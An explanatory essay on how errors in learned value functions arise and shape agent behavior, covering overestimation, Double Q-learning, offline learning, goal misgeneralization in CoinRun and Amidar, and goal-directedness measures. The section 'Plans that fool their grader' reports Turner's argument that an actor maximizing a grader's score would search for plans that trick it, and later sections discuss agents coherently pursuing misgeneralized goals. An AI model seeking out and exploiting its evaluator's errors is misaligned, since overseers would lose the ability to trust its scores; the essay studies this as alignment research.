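If all the actions in a state are equally good, it doesn't matter which one the agent picks. But errors in their estimates can still do harm through bootstrapping, because Q-learning uses the highest estimate in one state to update the value of the action that led there. Suppose an agent can enter one of two rooms. The first has ten actions, each worth 0.8, with independent estimation errors spread uniformly between −0.2 and 0.2. The second has a single action worth 0.9, which the agent estimates exactly. With γ = 0.9, entering the first room is worth 0.72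 and entering the second is worth 0.81. But the highest estimate in the first room averages 0.8 + 0.82 × 0.2, or about 0.96. Q-learning will on average value entering that room at about 0.87, so the agent is likely to choose the worse room.

Van Hasselt and colleagues argue that overestimating every value equally might do no harm, but that in practice overestimates differ between states, and bootstrapping spreads wrong information about which states are better.

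Thrun and Schwartz saw learning fail this way when they trained a simulated robot to drive around an obstacle to a goal. Their best method failed completely when the discount factor was 0.98. Discount factors close to 1 make the values at neighboring positions almost equal, so small errors can put them in the wrong order. In one of the less successful versions, the learned values often exceeded their targets by 10 or more, although the largest possible reward was 1.

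### What Double Q-learning corrects

Q-learning uses the same estimates to select the best next action and to evaluate it, so an error that helps an action win also inflates its value. Double Q-learning trains two value functions, Q₁ and Q₂, on different experience. When it updates Q₁, the target is

$$r + \gamma\, Q_2\big(s',\ \arg\max_b Q_1(s',b)\big)$$

Suppose two actions in the next state are both worth 0.9. Q₁ estimates them at 1 and 0.8, and Q₂ at 0.85 and 0.95. Ordinary Q-learning with Q₁ would use the value 1. Double Q-learning also selects the first action using Q₁, but uses Q₂'s estimate of its value, 0.85. This estimate is too low, but if the two functions' errors are unrelated, such estimates will be right on average when the actions are equally valuable.

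Double Q-learning corrects the values that training passes backwards from state to state, but a trained agent can still pick an action whose estimated value is too high.

Van Hasselt and colleagues found that DQN consistently overestimated values in the Atari games they examined. In two games the overestimates were extreme, and the agent's scores fell when the overestimation began. Their alternative, Double DQN, uses an older copy of the network to evaluate the action the current network selects. Its estimates were closer to the returns it obtained, and it played several games much better than DQN.

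An older copy of a network tends to make similar mistakes, so some of the bias remains. In *Deep Double Q-learning*, Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025) found that Double DQN overestimated values in 56 of 57 Atari games. They trained two value functions that share most of a network, each using the other to evaluate its choices. This reduced overestimation in 42 games and improved performance in 47.

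However, more accurate values did not always lead to better play. When Nagarajan and colleagues used two entirely separate networks, overestimation fell much further and some values became too low, but the improvement over Double DQN on their overall measure was 23% instead of 31%. Giving each of the separate networks its own store of experience reduced overestimation again and made performance substantially worse. This is less surprising because a greedy agent needs the right ranking more than accurate values.

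### Values that assume an impossible policy

Lu and colleagues identified a different source of error, called delusional bias. A table of values can combine any action in one state with any action in another. A function with a limited number of parameters can't always do this, because changing the parameters to give one action the highest value in one state may change which action has the highest value in another. The Q-learning update takes the maximum without accounting for this restriction, so training can use values that depend on combinations of actions the agent can never choose.

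In their example, an agent starts in the first of four states and can either stop or advance. Advancing from the fourth state gives a reward of 2 and ends the episode. Stopping in the first state gives 0.3 and has a 10% chance of moving the agent straight to the fourth state. Stopping otherwise ends the episode, and there are no other rewards or discounting. The value function has only two parameters, x and y:

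| State | Value of stopping | Value of advancing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | y | 0.8x |
| 2 | 0 | 0.8x |
| 3 | 0 | −x |
| 4 | y | −x |

The best plan is to advance every time and collect 2. But advancing from state 2 requires x to be positive, and advancing from state 3 requires x to be negative, so no setting of the parameters produces this plan. The best achievable policy stops in state 1 and advances if it lands in state 4. Its value is 0.3 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.5, and setting x to −2 and y to 0.5 produces it.

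Q-learning doesn't find these parameters. When x is negative, advancing from state 3 looks valuable, so the update pushes up the value of advancing from state 2. It can do so only by raising x, which lowers the values of advancing from states 3 and 4. If the agent explores half the time, learning settles at about x = −0.235 and y = 0.279. In state 4, stopping then scores 0.279 and advancing scores 0.235, so the agent stops and misses the reward of 2. The policy is worth only 0.3.

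The two parameters can represent a better policy, so the function's limited accuracy doesn't explain this failure. Double Q-learning doesn't fix it, because noise doesn't cause it. Lu and colleagues show that more data and computation don't remove the bias, and that it can affect any function of limited capacity, including a neural network of fixed size. They solve this by recording which choices each value depends on and discarding values that depend on incompatible choices. This method provably finds the best policy that the function can represent, but it requires storing several candidate values for each action.

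The bias can also make the values misleading as predictions. If the learner in this example trains on batches of experience from state 4, then 3, 2 and 1, it values advancing from state 1 as though it could follow the best plan all the way to the reward of 2.

### Learning from fixed data

An agent that keeps acting while it learns can discover some of its mistakes. If it overestimates an action's value, it tends to take that action, and the result lowers the estimate. An agent that learns only from a fixed set of recorded experience can't do this.

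Suppose the corridor data consist of one trip, three steps right from A and out of the exit. The data give the correct value of 1 for stepping right from C, but don't include a step left from there. A neural network still outputs a value for that step, say 1.2. Training then sets the value of stepping right from B to 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08 and of stepping right from A to 0.97. If the remaining values are accurate, the agent walks to C, steps left, returns to C and repeats this forever, so it never gets the reward even though every action in its data was optimal.

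With a learning rate of 1, a single real step left from C would lower that value to 0.9 × 1.08 = 0.97. The agent would leave by the right exit the next time it reached C.

A learned value function can be wrong outside its data even when it fits that data perfectly. Fujimoto and others named such mistakes extrapolation error in 2019. Van Hasselt and colleagues demonstrated the problem by fitting polynomials to the exact values of ten equally good actions, using only some of the states. The more flexible polynomials matched all the sampled values but had larger errors between those states, which made the highest estimates too high.

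Marino and colleagues distinguish two ways of dealing with the problem in learning from fixed data. Fujimoto and others kept the policy close to the actions in the data. Other methods change how the Q-network learns. One of these is Conservative Q-learning, which Kumar and others introduced in 2020. A common version adds a penalty to the usual prediction error:

$$\log \sum_a e^{Q(s,a)} - Q(s,a_{\text{data}})$$

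Reducing the penalty lowers the values of actions in general and raises the value of the action in the data. In C, where stepping left has a value of 1.2 and stepping right has a value of 1, the penalty lowers the first and raises the second at the same rate. The data contain the true outcome of stepping right, so the prediction error keeps that value from rising far above 1. Nothing keeps the value of stepping left from falling, so it falls until stepping right has the higher value.

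This pessimism protects the agent from unfamiliar actions that look better than they are, but it also makes the agent avoid unfamiliar actions that are better than the familiar ones. If the left exit gave a reward of 2, an agent trained pessimistically on the same trip would still go right.

### More data, longer tasks and more training

More experience reduces some of these errors. *ADDQ* (2025) derives a lower bound on Q-learning's overestimation in a simple problem with k actions and noisy rewards. After n episodes, the bias is at least of the order

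$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{k \log k}{n}}$$

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Four times as many episodes halve the bound, but more actions raise it.

Longer tasks require more accurate values. Thrun and Schwartz calculated how large the errors could be before they would expect Q-learning to fail, assuming five actions, a single reward of 1 at the goal and the worst case for overestimation. The limit is 0.065 for a route of 10 steps, 0.0056 for 100 steps and 0.00055 for 1,000 steps. Choosing a better discount factor can't raise these limits.

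When Nagarajan and colleagues doubled the number of updates per step of experience, their agents performed worse on a set of 11 Atari games. They suggest that frequent updates make the network overfit and make its training data change too quickly. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) reviews remedies such as averaging several past networks or taking the lowest estimate from a group. It concludes that researchers have mostly addressed bias in the training targets and have given less attention to other influences on how values develop.

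### Plans that fool their grader

Nothing in the system looks for the errors described so far. Turner has argued that some proposed AI designs would do much worse, because they would give an agent a reason to seek out errors. In these designs, an actor proposes plans and a grader evaluates them. Suppose we want diamonds, and the grader estimates how many each plan will produce. If the actor's only aim is a high grade, a plan that tricks the grader into a huge estimate is better than one that produces real diamonds, so the actor searches for ways to trick the grader.

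Turner compares two children. One wants to work hard at school, and the other wants to do whatever his mother would judge to be hard work. They behave alike at first. As the second child becomes cleverer, he notices that irrelevant things affect his mother's judgment. For example, she has a crush on the gym teacher, so she rates plans higher if they involve time near the teacher. Eventually he may find bizarre plans that she would rate above any amount of work. The first child has no reason to look for such plans.

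The argument relies on the same selection effect as maximization bias, which decision theorists call the optimizer's curse. The more plans an agent compares, the more likely it is that the winning plan scored highest because of an error. Turner was about 95% confident that nobody would train a grader able to withstand an actor of similar intelligence, and recommended abandoning such designs.

Rohin Shah agreed that the risk was important but doubted that the alternatives avoided it. For example, a mother who tries to make her child value hard work might produce a child who values difficult challenges and enrolls in harder and harder courses while his grades get worse. Shah also argued that a grader doesn't have to be perfect, only good enough that the actor can't find its remaining errors, and that it could examine the reasoning behind a plan as well as the plan itself.

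Turner replied that an agent's own values can be imperfect without causing disaster, because the agent isn't trying to exploit their flaws. Shah wasn't convinced, arguing that an agent that values diamonds might wonder whether a cheaper process leaves too many impurities for the result to count as diamond. Looking for such processes would also test the limits of the agent's concept of diamond. Turner and Shah disagree about whether ordinary optimization finds the flaws in an agent's values as readily as an actor finds the flaws in its grader.

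Wei Dai raised the concern that maximizing systems might outcompete others. Turner thought the opposite, because an agent that searches every possible plan has to spend effort guarding against plans it would wrongly rate highly.

Another commenter pointed out that sampling plausible plans is very different from searching for the highest-scoring one. A language model asked for a long essay praising a company will usually write something reasonable. A search through all possible texts for the highest-scoring one might return the word "good" repeated hundreds of times.

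### When the agent compares only a few actions

A greedy agent always takes the action its critic scores highest, but it is the kind of agent Turner describes only if it is trying to achieve a high evaluation. Someone who thinks of a few plans and picks the one that seems best doesn't meet this condition. Neither does DQN's argmax, because it receives a fixed list of actions and can't invent one that would fool the critic.

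Turner also expects the problem to be mild when there are few possible actions, but not when an action can be something as varied as three paragraphs of English. As a rough illustration, suppose each option has a one-in-a-million chance of being badly overrated by the critic, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of 18 joystick actions is badly overrated is then about 0.002%. If a planner uses an equally fallible critic to score every sequence of five such actions, it compares 18⁵, or about 1.9 million, options, and the chance rises to about 85%.

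A DQN agent also scores 1.8 million actions over 100,000 choices, so it will probably run into a bad error eventually. But it won't have searched for the error, and if it can recover from the resulting mistake, the harm may be small.

Designs that search harder over actions are more exposed to errors in the learned values. For example, the five-step optimizer of Marino and colleagues led to more overestimation than an ordinary actor did. Taking the lower of two critics' estimates, as TD3 does, is the same as subtracting one standard deviation from their average. On a simulated four-legged robot, subtracting 2.5 standard deviations reduced the overestimation. If the critics give 1 and 0.6, the larger penalty lowers the target from 0.6 to 0.3. Subtracting too much makes the estimates so low that it harms training.

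Robots that rank proposals from an imitation policy are less affected by errors in the critic's values if they sample only a few proposals, because the critic can choose only among movements the policy might have made anyway.

Training can lead a greedy agent towards its critic's errors from several steps away, as a search might, even though the agent compares only two actions at a time. In the fixed-data corridor, the critic overestimated the value of stepping left from C at 1.2. Without any searching by the agent, bootstrapping passed this false value back to B and A, raising the scores of the steps that lead to C. If another route had offered a real reward worth 0.95 from A, the agent would have rejected it for the false 0.97.

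## Coherent and incoherent behavior in unfamiliar situations

A greedy agent with wrong values still picks an action in every state. It may steadily pursue the wrong thing, or its actions may not lead to any goal. Either can happen in the corridor, and either way an agent that starts in A collects nothing.

### A loop between two squares

Suppose five of the agent's six values are exact, but its value for stepping left from B is 0.95 instead of 0.729. In A it steps right, because 0.81 is higher than 0. In B it steps left, because 0.95 is higher than 0.9, so it moves back and forth between A and B forever.

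To look for a goal behind this behavior, we can calculate each action's implied reward, which is the action's value minus the discounted value of the best action in the square it leads to.

| Step | Value | Discounted best value there | Implied reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, left | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A, right | 0.81 | 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855 | −0.045 |
| B, left | 0.95 | 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.729 | 0.221 |
| B, right | 0.9 | 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 | 0 |
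| C, left | 0.81 | 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855 | −0.045 |
| C, right | 1 | 0 | 1 |

With these rewards, looping would be the best policy. An agent in B would gain 0.221 for stepping left, lose 0.045 for stepping right again, and so on, for a discounted total of 0.95. But the rewards are an ad hoc mix of the original reward at the right exit, a bonus for one particular step, and a penalty for each step into B that offsets B's inflated value. They only restate the error as rewards, so we can't use them to predict what the agent would do in a longer corridor.

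Simpler rewards don't fit the agent's behavior either. "Leave by the right exit" predicts its choices in A and C, but not in B. "Visit A as often as possible" predicts its choices in A and B, but not in C, where an agent with that goal would step left and this one leaves by the right exit.

### A marker at the wrong exit

Now suppose that the critic is a network that sees a picture of the corridor. During training the green marker always hung at the rewarded exit, and the network learned to track it. Someone then moves the marker to the left exit but leaves the reward at the right one. The network outputs the mirror image of its old values:

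| Square | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.81 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.729 |
| C | 0.81 | 0 |

The agent walks left from every square and receives a reward of 0 when it leaves. A reward function that gives 1 for leaving by the marked exit and 0 for everything else fits all six values. We could have written this function down before anyone moved the marker. It also predicts that the agent will go right if the marker is moved back to the right exit.

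The mirrored values are off by 0.39 on average, compared with 0.04 for the looping agent's values, which are wrong in only one entry. Coherence therefore doesn't depend on how large the errors are.

### When errors add up to a goal

The mirrored values all changed because of one feature, and they are still consistent with each other. Stepping left from B has a value of 0.9 because the best value in A is 1, and stepping left from C has a value of 0.81 because the best value in B is 0.9. The looping agent's values are inconsistent. Unless the step itself earns a bonus, the value of 0.95 would be correct only if the best value in A were about 1.06, but the best value in A is 0.81.

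Errors caused by a single shared feature can still produce incoherent behavior. Suppose the agent blocks the marker from view when it stands in A, so the network outputs its original values there, 0 for left and 0.81 for right. In B and C it outputs the mirrored values. An agent that starts in C walks left to B and left again to A, then steps right. It ends up in the same loop as before because the higher-valued action is right in A and left in B.

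Errors in the value function make the agent pursue a goal coherently when they come from a feature that many situations share and are consistent between neighboring states. Local, independent errors usually make it loop, stall or reverse. The consistency doesn't have to be exact, because additional errors don't change the agent's choices if they are too small to close the gap in estimated value between the top two actions.

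Suppose the corridor is longer, with ten squares, and errors reverse the agent's choice in each square with a probability of 10%. If the reversals are independent, an agent that starts at the left end reaches the right exit 35% of the time, leaves by the left exit 10% of the time, and gets stuck pacing between two squares the remaining 55% of the time. If one misread feature instead reverses all ten choices together, the error rate in each square is still 10%, but the agent reaches the right exit 90% of the time, leaves by the left exit 10% of the time, and never paces.

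### What training favors

A network can learn to follow the wrong feature only if that feature usually accompanies reward in training. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that training for the highest average return is vulnerable to this error when situations that separate the feature from reward are rare enough. If the marker hangs at the wrong exit in one training episode out of a thousand, an agent that follows it loses only about 0.1% of the available return. The paper proposes minimizing the largest expected shortfall instead, so that rare episodes still influence training.

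In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) expect agents to learn substitute goals that are easier to learn than the intended one, for example because they use simpler features or come up more often. They also think the training environment must be varied, because otherwise an agent tends to memorize action sequences that fail anywhere else.

The learning rule also affects how much a network generalizes. Researchers use "interference" for the extent to which an update in one state changes a network's predictions in others. A table has no interference. A network needs some to generalize, but interference also lets a single feature cause errors in many states at once. Bengio, Pineau and Precup (2020), in *Interference and Generalization in Temporal Difference Learning*, found that temporal-difference learning, which includes Q-learning,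 easily leads to networks with low interference that generalize too little. The effect seemed to be reversed in supervised learning. They suspect that bootstrapping is responsible.

Lyle, Rowland and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Dynamics and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, offer a mathematical explanation. They fix the policy and split the error in a value table into patterns across the states. Each pattern has a number λ, which is 1 if the pattern is the same everywhere and −1 if it flips sign with every step. After training for time t, the remaining fraction of a pattern is

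$$e^{-t(1-\gamma\lambda)}$$

With γ = 0.9, the uniform pattern shrinks at a rate of 0.1 and the alternating pattern at a rate of 1.9, which is 19 times as fast. Temporal-difference learning therefore learns sharp local differences before broad structure. Lyle and colleagues argue that this pushes networks toward treating states separately. In their experiments, value-based agents updated much like a lookup table, while updating a policy gradient network in one state greatly changed its policy in others.

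This suggests that greedy agents are more prone to local errors, and so to incoherent behavior, than actors trained by policy gradients. Developers can counteract this tendency. Lyle and colleagues found that training a new network to imitate a finished policy improved performance on unfamiliar levels of Procgen, a set of games with randomly generated levels.

Critics also seem to memorize more than actors do. *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcin, McInroe et al., 2025) compared PPO agents whose actor and critic share a network with agents whose actor and critic have separate networks. In Procgen, the separate critic's representation contained 35% more information about which training level the agent was in than the shared representation did, while the separate actor's contained 20% less. A critic that recognizes individual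 levels can learn the values for each level separately, and those values offer little guidance in a new level.

### An Amidar agent that stands still

The most direct evidence about greedy agents comes from Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained an improved version of DQN to play *Amidar*, an Atari game similar to *Pac-Man*. The player moves along a grid of lines, scores the first time it covers each line segment, and must avoid five enemies.

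The researchers built their own copy of the game to start the trained agent in states it could never have reached. They filled in one to four segments in advance, added a segment, removed some enemies, moved one enemy along its path, or changed the player's starting position. They also had the agent take over games begun by humans or other agents, and continue games in which it had just taken 10 or 20 random actions.

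In the ordinary game, the agent's value estimates were close to the returns it later received, and the errors were spread evenly around zero. In the altered and unfamiliar states, it always overestimated its returns. Conditions with larger overestimates also had lower scores. In one example, filling in one segment cut the agent's reward by a factor of ten, even though this left the agent slightly closer to finishing the level.

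The agent did worst with filled segments and new starting positions. It mostly stood still and often lost without covering any segments. Agents trained under these two conditions scored 77% and 90% as much as the original agent did in the ordinary game, so the changes had not made the game much harder.

Standing still looks incoherent, because an agent pursuing the wrong goal would be expected to go somewhere. Overestimating every action equally would not have made the agent stand still, so the errors must also have changed which action scored highest. Witty and colleagues found that in the worst conditions the network's internal activity was unusually far from anything in training, so the agent apparently had no familiar feature to follow.

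The training was also very uniform, since every game began from the same position with enemies on a fixed schedule. When the researchers began each training game with 50 random actions, the agent's total reward nearly doubled in games that humans had started and in all the altered states. Training the original agent for longer made it generalize slightly worse.

Newer value-based agents are fragile too. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025), Blüml, Tatai and colleagues tested DQN, two of its successors, PPO and other agents on modified versions of 17 Atari games. Most of the changes, such as stopping all the cars in a road-crossing game, made the games simpler. Every kind of agent scored significantly lower on the modified games overall, although one policy gradient method, IMPALA, remained above human level on average. Human players adapted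 much better in a study with 128 people.

A lower score doesn't show whether an agent became aimless or followed the wrong feature. Earlier research found that *Pong* agents judge the ball's height from the opponent's paddle, which normally moves with the ball. If the paddle stays still while the ball approaches, agents can miss the ball. Unlike the *Amidar* agent, such an agent could be making the same mistake in every rally.

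### What actors and critics track in CoinRun

CoinRun is a platform game with randomly generated levels. The agent starts on the left, avoids obstacles and receives a reward for reaching a coin. In training, the coin is always at the right end, beside a wall. Langosco and colleagues trained PPO agents on this version and then put the coin in random places. The agents generally ignored it and ran competently to the end of the level.

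They also examined the critic separately by giving it 950 images from different stages of the levels, with and without a visible coin. Its value estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference.

Making the end wall permeable tested whether the actor had learned the same goal as the critic. The critic's value estimate was highest just before the wall, where the coin had been in training. But in all 114 cases where the actor reached the wall, it kept going right and passed through. The actor had learned something like "move right", while the critic had learned something like "get to the wall".

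An agent that chose actions by this critic's values, using an accurate model of where each action leads, would presumably run to the wall and stay there. It would be coherently pursuing the wrong thing, because the same feature would guide it across many different levels. But Langosco and colleagues didn't build such an agent, and high values at the wall don't guarantee that the values along the way would lead an agent there.

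Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeats the experiment and reports that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to find coins anywhere.

In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied which objects affect the estimate of a CoinRun critic, which in effect estimated the chance of finishing the level. They used attribution, a method that divides a network's output among the features in its input. Coins raised the critic's estimate, and buzzsaws and enemies lowered it. This doesn't necessarily contradict the finding that the coin made no difference, because the two groups used slightly different versions of the game, and Hilton and colleagues did not move the coin away from the wall.

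In two documented cases, a PPO agent's critic briefly detected something that wasn't there. In one, a curved shape in the background registered as a coin, and the critic's estimate jumped from 95% to 98% for a single step. In the other, the agent itself registered as a buzzsaw, and the estimate fell from 94% to 85%. Neither error affected the agent's behavior, and PPO doesn't use the critic to choose actions anyway. In a greedy agent, a similar error could change one move, but the values would be back to normal on the next step.

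A lasting change to a feature had a much more consistent effect. Hilton and colleagues edited the network to make it partly blind to buzzsaws. The agent then failed 12.76% of levels because of buzzsaws, up from 0.37%, while failures from other causes barely changed. The agent had relied on one feature to avoid buzzsaws in thousands of different levels, so damaging that feature caused the same kind of mistake throughout.

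When Hilton and colleagues trained an agent on only 100 levels, its critic's value estimate rose smoothly as the agent advanced, apparently because the critic had memorized how many steps remained. The critic also relied on irrelevant background objects. This agent finished over 99.9% of its training levels but only 62% to 64% of new ones. With 100,000 training levels, agents finished about 99% of new levels. Hilton and colleagues suggest that varied training leads networks to develop features people can interpret, but call this hypothesis "highly unproven".

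### Predicting which feature wins

A wrong goal's coherence is easier to test if the agent has to make many choices it never faced in training. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 PPO agents to reach objects of particular colors and shapes in small mazes. Some agents trained on one object and others on two in succession. The researchers then tested each agent on all 276 pairs of 24 objects, placing both objects of a pair in a maze and recording which the agent reached first.

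They gave every object one score per agent and assumed that the probability of choosing object X over object Y depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$\Pr(X \text{ over } Y) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\text{score}(X) - \text{score}(Y))}}$$

Scores fitted to three-quarters of the pairs correctly predicted which object the agent chose more often in 89.73% of the remaining pairs. Training did not require this consistency, because the agents had only had one object to aim for at a time. Preferences from the first stage of training also persisted after the second.

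It is harder to predict which feature an agent will follow. Brown and Young found that shape usually mattered more than color. But when Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line and then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem 89% of the time.

These were policies, so the results don't tell us how consistent a greedy agent's preferences would be. Recent work on critics has mostly measured how accurate or useful they are in new situations. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) compares a critic that generates text with a conventional one for training language models. The generative critic had a modestly lower squared error on problems like those in training, and less than half the conventional critic's error on harder mathematics problems. *WCM* (2026) finds that a robot policy's performance in unfamiliar situations first improved during training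 and then fell. Replacing the critic's output with zero during training improved performance in those situations, which suggests that the critic had overfitted and made the actor overfit too. Neither result shows whether the critics' errors pointed toward a common goal.

### Measuring how well a goal predicts behavior

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, propose a general measure based on Dennett's idea that we can treat a system as having goals if this helps us predict what it does. They call it maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. For a Markov decision process, it is

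$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\beta}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_t \left(\log \pi_\beta(a_t \mid s_t) - \log \frac{1}{|A|}\right)\right]$$

π is the policy we are measuring, U is a proposed utility function and |A| is the number of actions. The policy π<sub>β</sub> pursues U, acting at random when β is zero and coming closer to always taking the best action as β grows. MEG uses the β that best predicts π's behavior, and measures how much better that prediction is than guessing at random.

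In the paper's example, a mouse can go left or right, with cheese on one side. If the mouse goes toward the cheese 80% of the time, the best prediction has an average log probability of −0.50, compared with −0.69 for a random guess, so the mouse's MEG is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes toward the cheese has a MEG of 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two actions.

Another experiment tested agents in a small grid with a goal and a cliff. MEG fell toward zero as an agent's actions became more random. It also fell as the goal area grew, because reaching an easy goal is weaker evidence that an agent is aiming for it.

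In the corridor, MEG gives the marker-following agent a perfect score for the goal of reaching the marked exit as soon as possible. If the agent starts in C, it makes three choices and scores 3 × 0.69, or about 2.1. But the looping agent can also get a perfect score. If it starts in A, the goal of visiting A as often as possible predicts every step it takes. After 100 steps its score is about 69, because MEG adds up the evidence from every choice.

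We found this goal only by watching the loop, and it doesn't predict the agent's behavior when the agent starts in C. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that MEG measures how well a goal predicts behavior in the situations tested, and that the score can change in new ones. They suggest that true goals might be those that still predict behavior in new situations, but leave this to future work.

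MEG has other limits too. An agent that reliably avoids the marked exit can score as high as one that seeks it. Any deterministic policy gets the maximum score if the utility function can refer to the agent's own actions, and a greedy agent is deterministic except when values tie. Calculating MEG also requires running different policies in the environment, which may take too much computation in large environments.

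Langosco and colleagues use a related test to estimate whether an agent moving through a grid was heading for some particular square or following an arbitrary rule. The test gave a probability of over 99.9% that an agent was pursuing a goal when the agent went to the place where the goal used to be, and 7% when it had memorized a route and moved randomly elsewhere.

*The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) separates errors in a different way, using a standard formula from statistics:

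$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

It treats bias as consistent pursuit of the wrong objective, and variance as inconsistent results. But a frozen greedy agent does the same thing every time we run it from the same square, so even the loop between A and B has no variance. To detect the incoherence, we would have to vary the starting square or the corridor, or compare several separately trained agents.

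### Whether coherence requires search

In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues assumed that search makes objectives coherent. They reasoned that an optimizer calculates its behavior from its objective, so it should keep pursuing that objective when the environment changes.

Hubinger later said more about this on AXRP, Filan's podcast about AI safety research. He argued that when a system selects from a large space of options by some criterion, that criterion strongly shapes the output and so becomes a kind of objective. He added that a system that searches and one that follows a set of heuristics could behave identically in training but generalize very differently.

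Barnett argued in *Malign generalization without internal search* that a system can competently do the wrong thing without searching. He imagined a lunar lander that always trains with a red landing pad and learns simple rules, such as firing its thrusters to move left when red ground is to the left. If the real pad is later blue and a crater is red, the lander will steer skillfully into the crater. Barnett pointed out that we could equally well describe the lander as mistaken about where the pad is or as having a different goal from ours.

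Barnett thought the same structure could work in much more capable systems, with an outer set of rules that calls complicated subroutines. Hubinger replied that this was "just optimization where the objective is determined by a switch statement", and that such an objective would be fairly easy to interpret. Barnett answered that an objective full of special cases explains no more than the system's source code does. We could equally say that a calculator maximizes the probability of giving the outputs that its code produces.

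The corridor case supports Barnett's main claim. The marker-following agent and the looping agent use the same argmax, but only the marker-following agent behaves coherently. If the argmax counts as search, then search is not sufficient for coherence, because the looping agent also uses it. If the argmax doesn't count as search, then search is not necessary for coherence, because the marker-following agent pursues the marked exit without it.

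But the 2019 assumption is more plausible for systems that search further ahead. If the looping agent had an accurate model and searched through to the exits, it would calculate that the right exit gives 1 and the loop gives nothing, so its wrong value for stepping left from B would no longer matter. Search would not help if the agent's estimate of the reward depended on the marker, because the agent would then calculate the best route to the marked exit and take it. Search can therefore override isolated errors in the values without correcting a shared error about the goal, which makes coherent pursuit of the wrong goal more likely.

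Hubinger was "pretty uncertain", but he also thought that without optimization, a system would not be capable in enough situations to pose a serious risk. Barnett's lander has no rule for a boulder between it and the red crater. Similarly, a shut door could stop the marker-following agent, as it stopped the original corridor agent.
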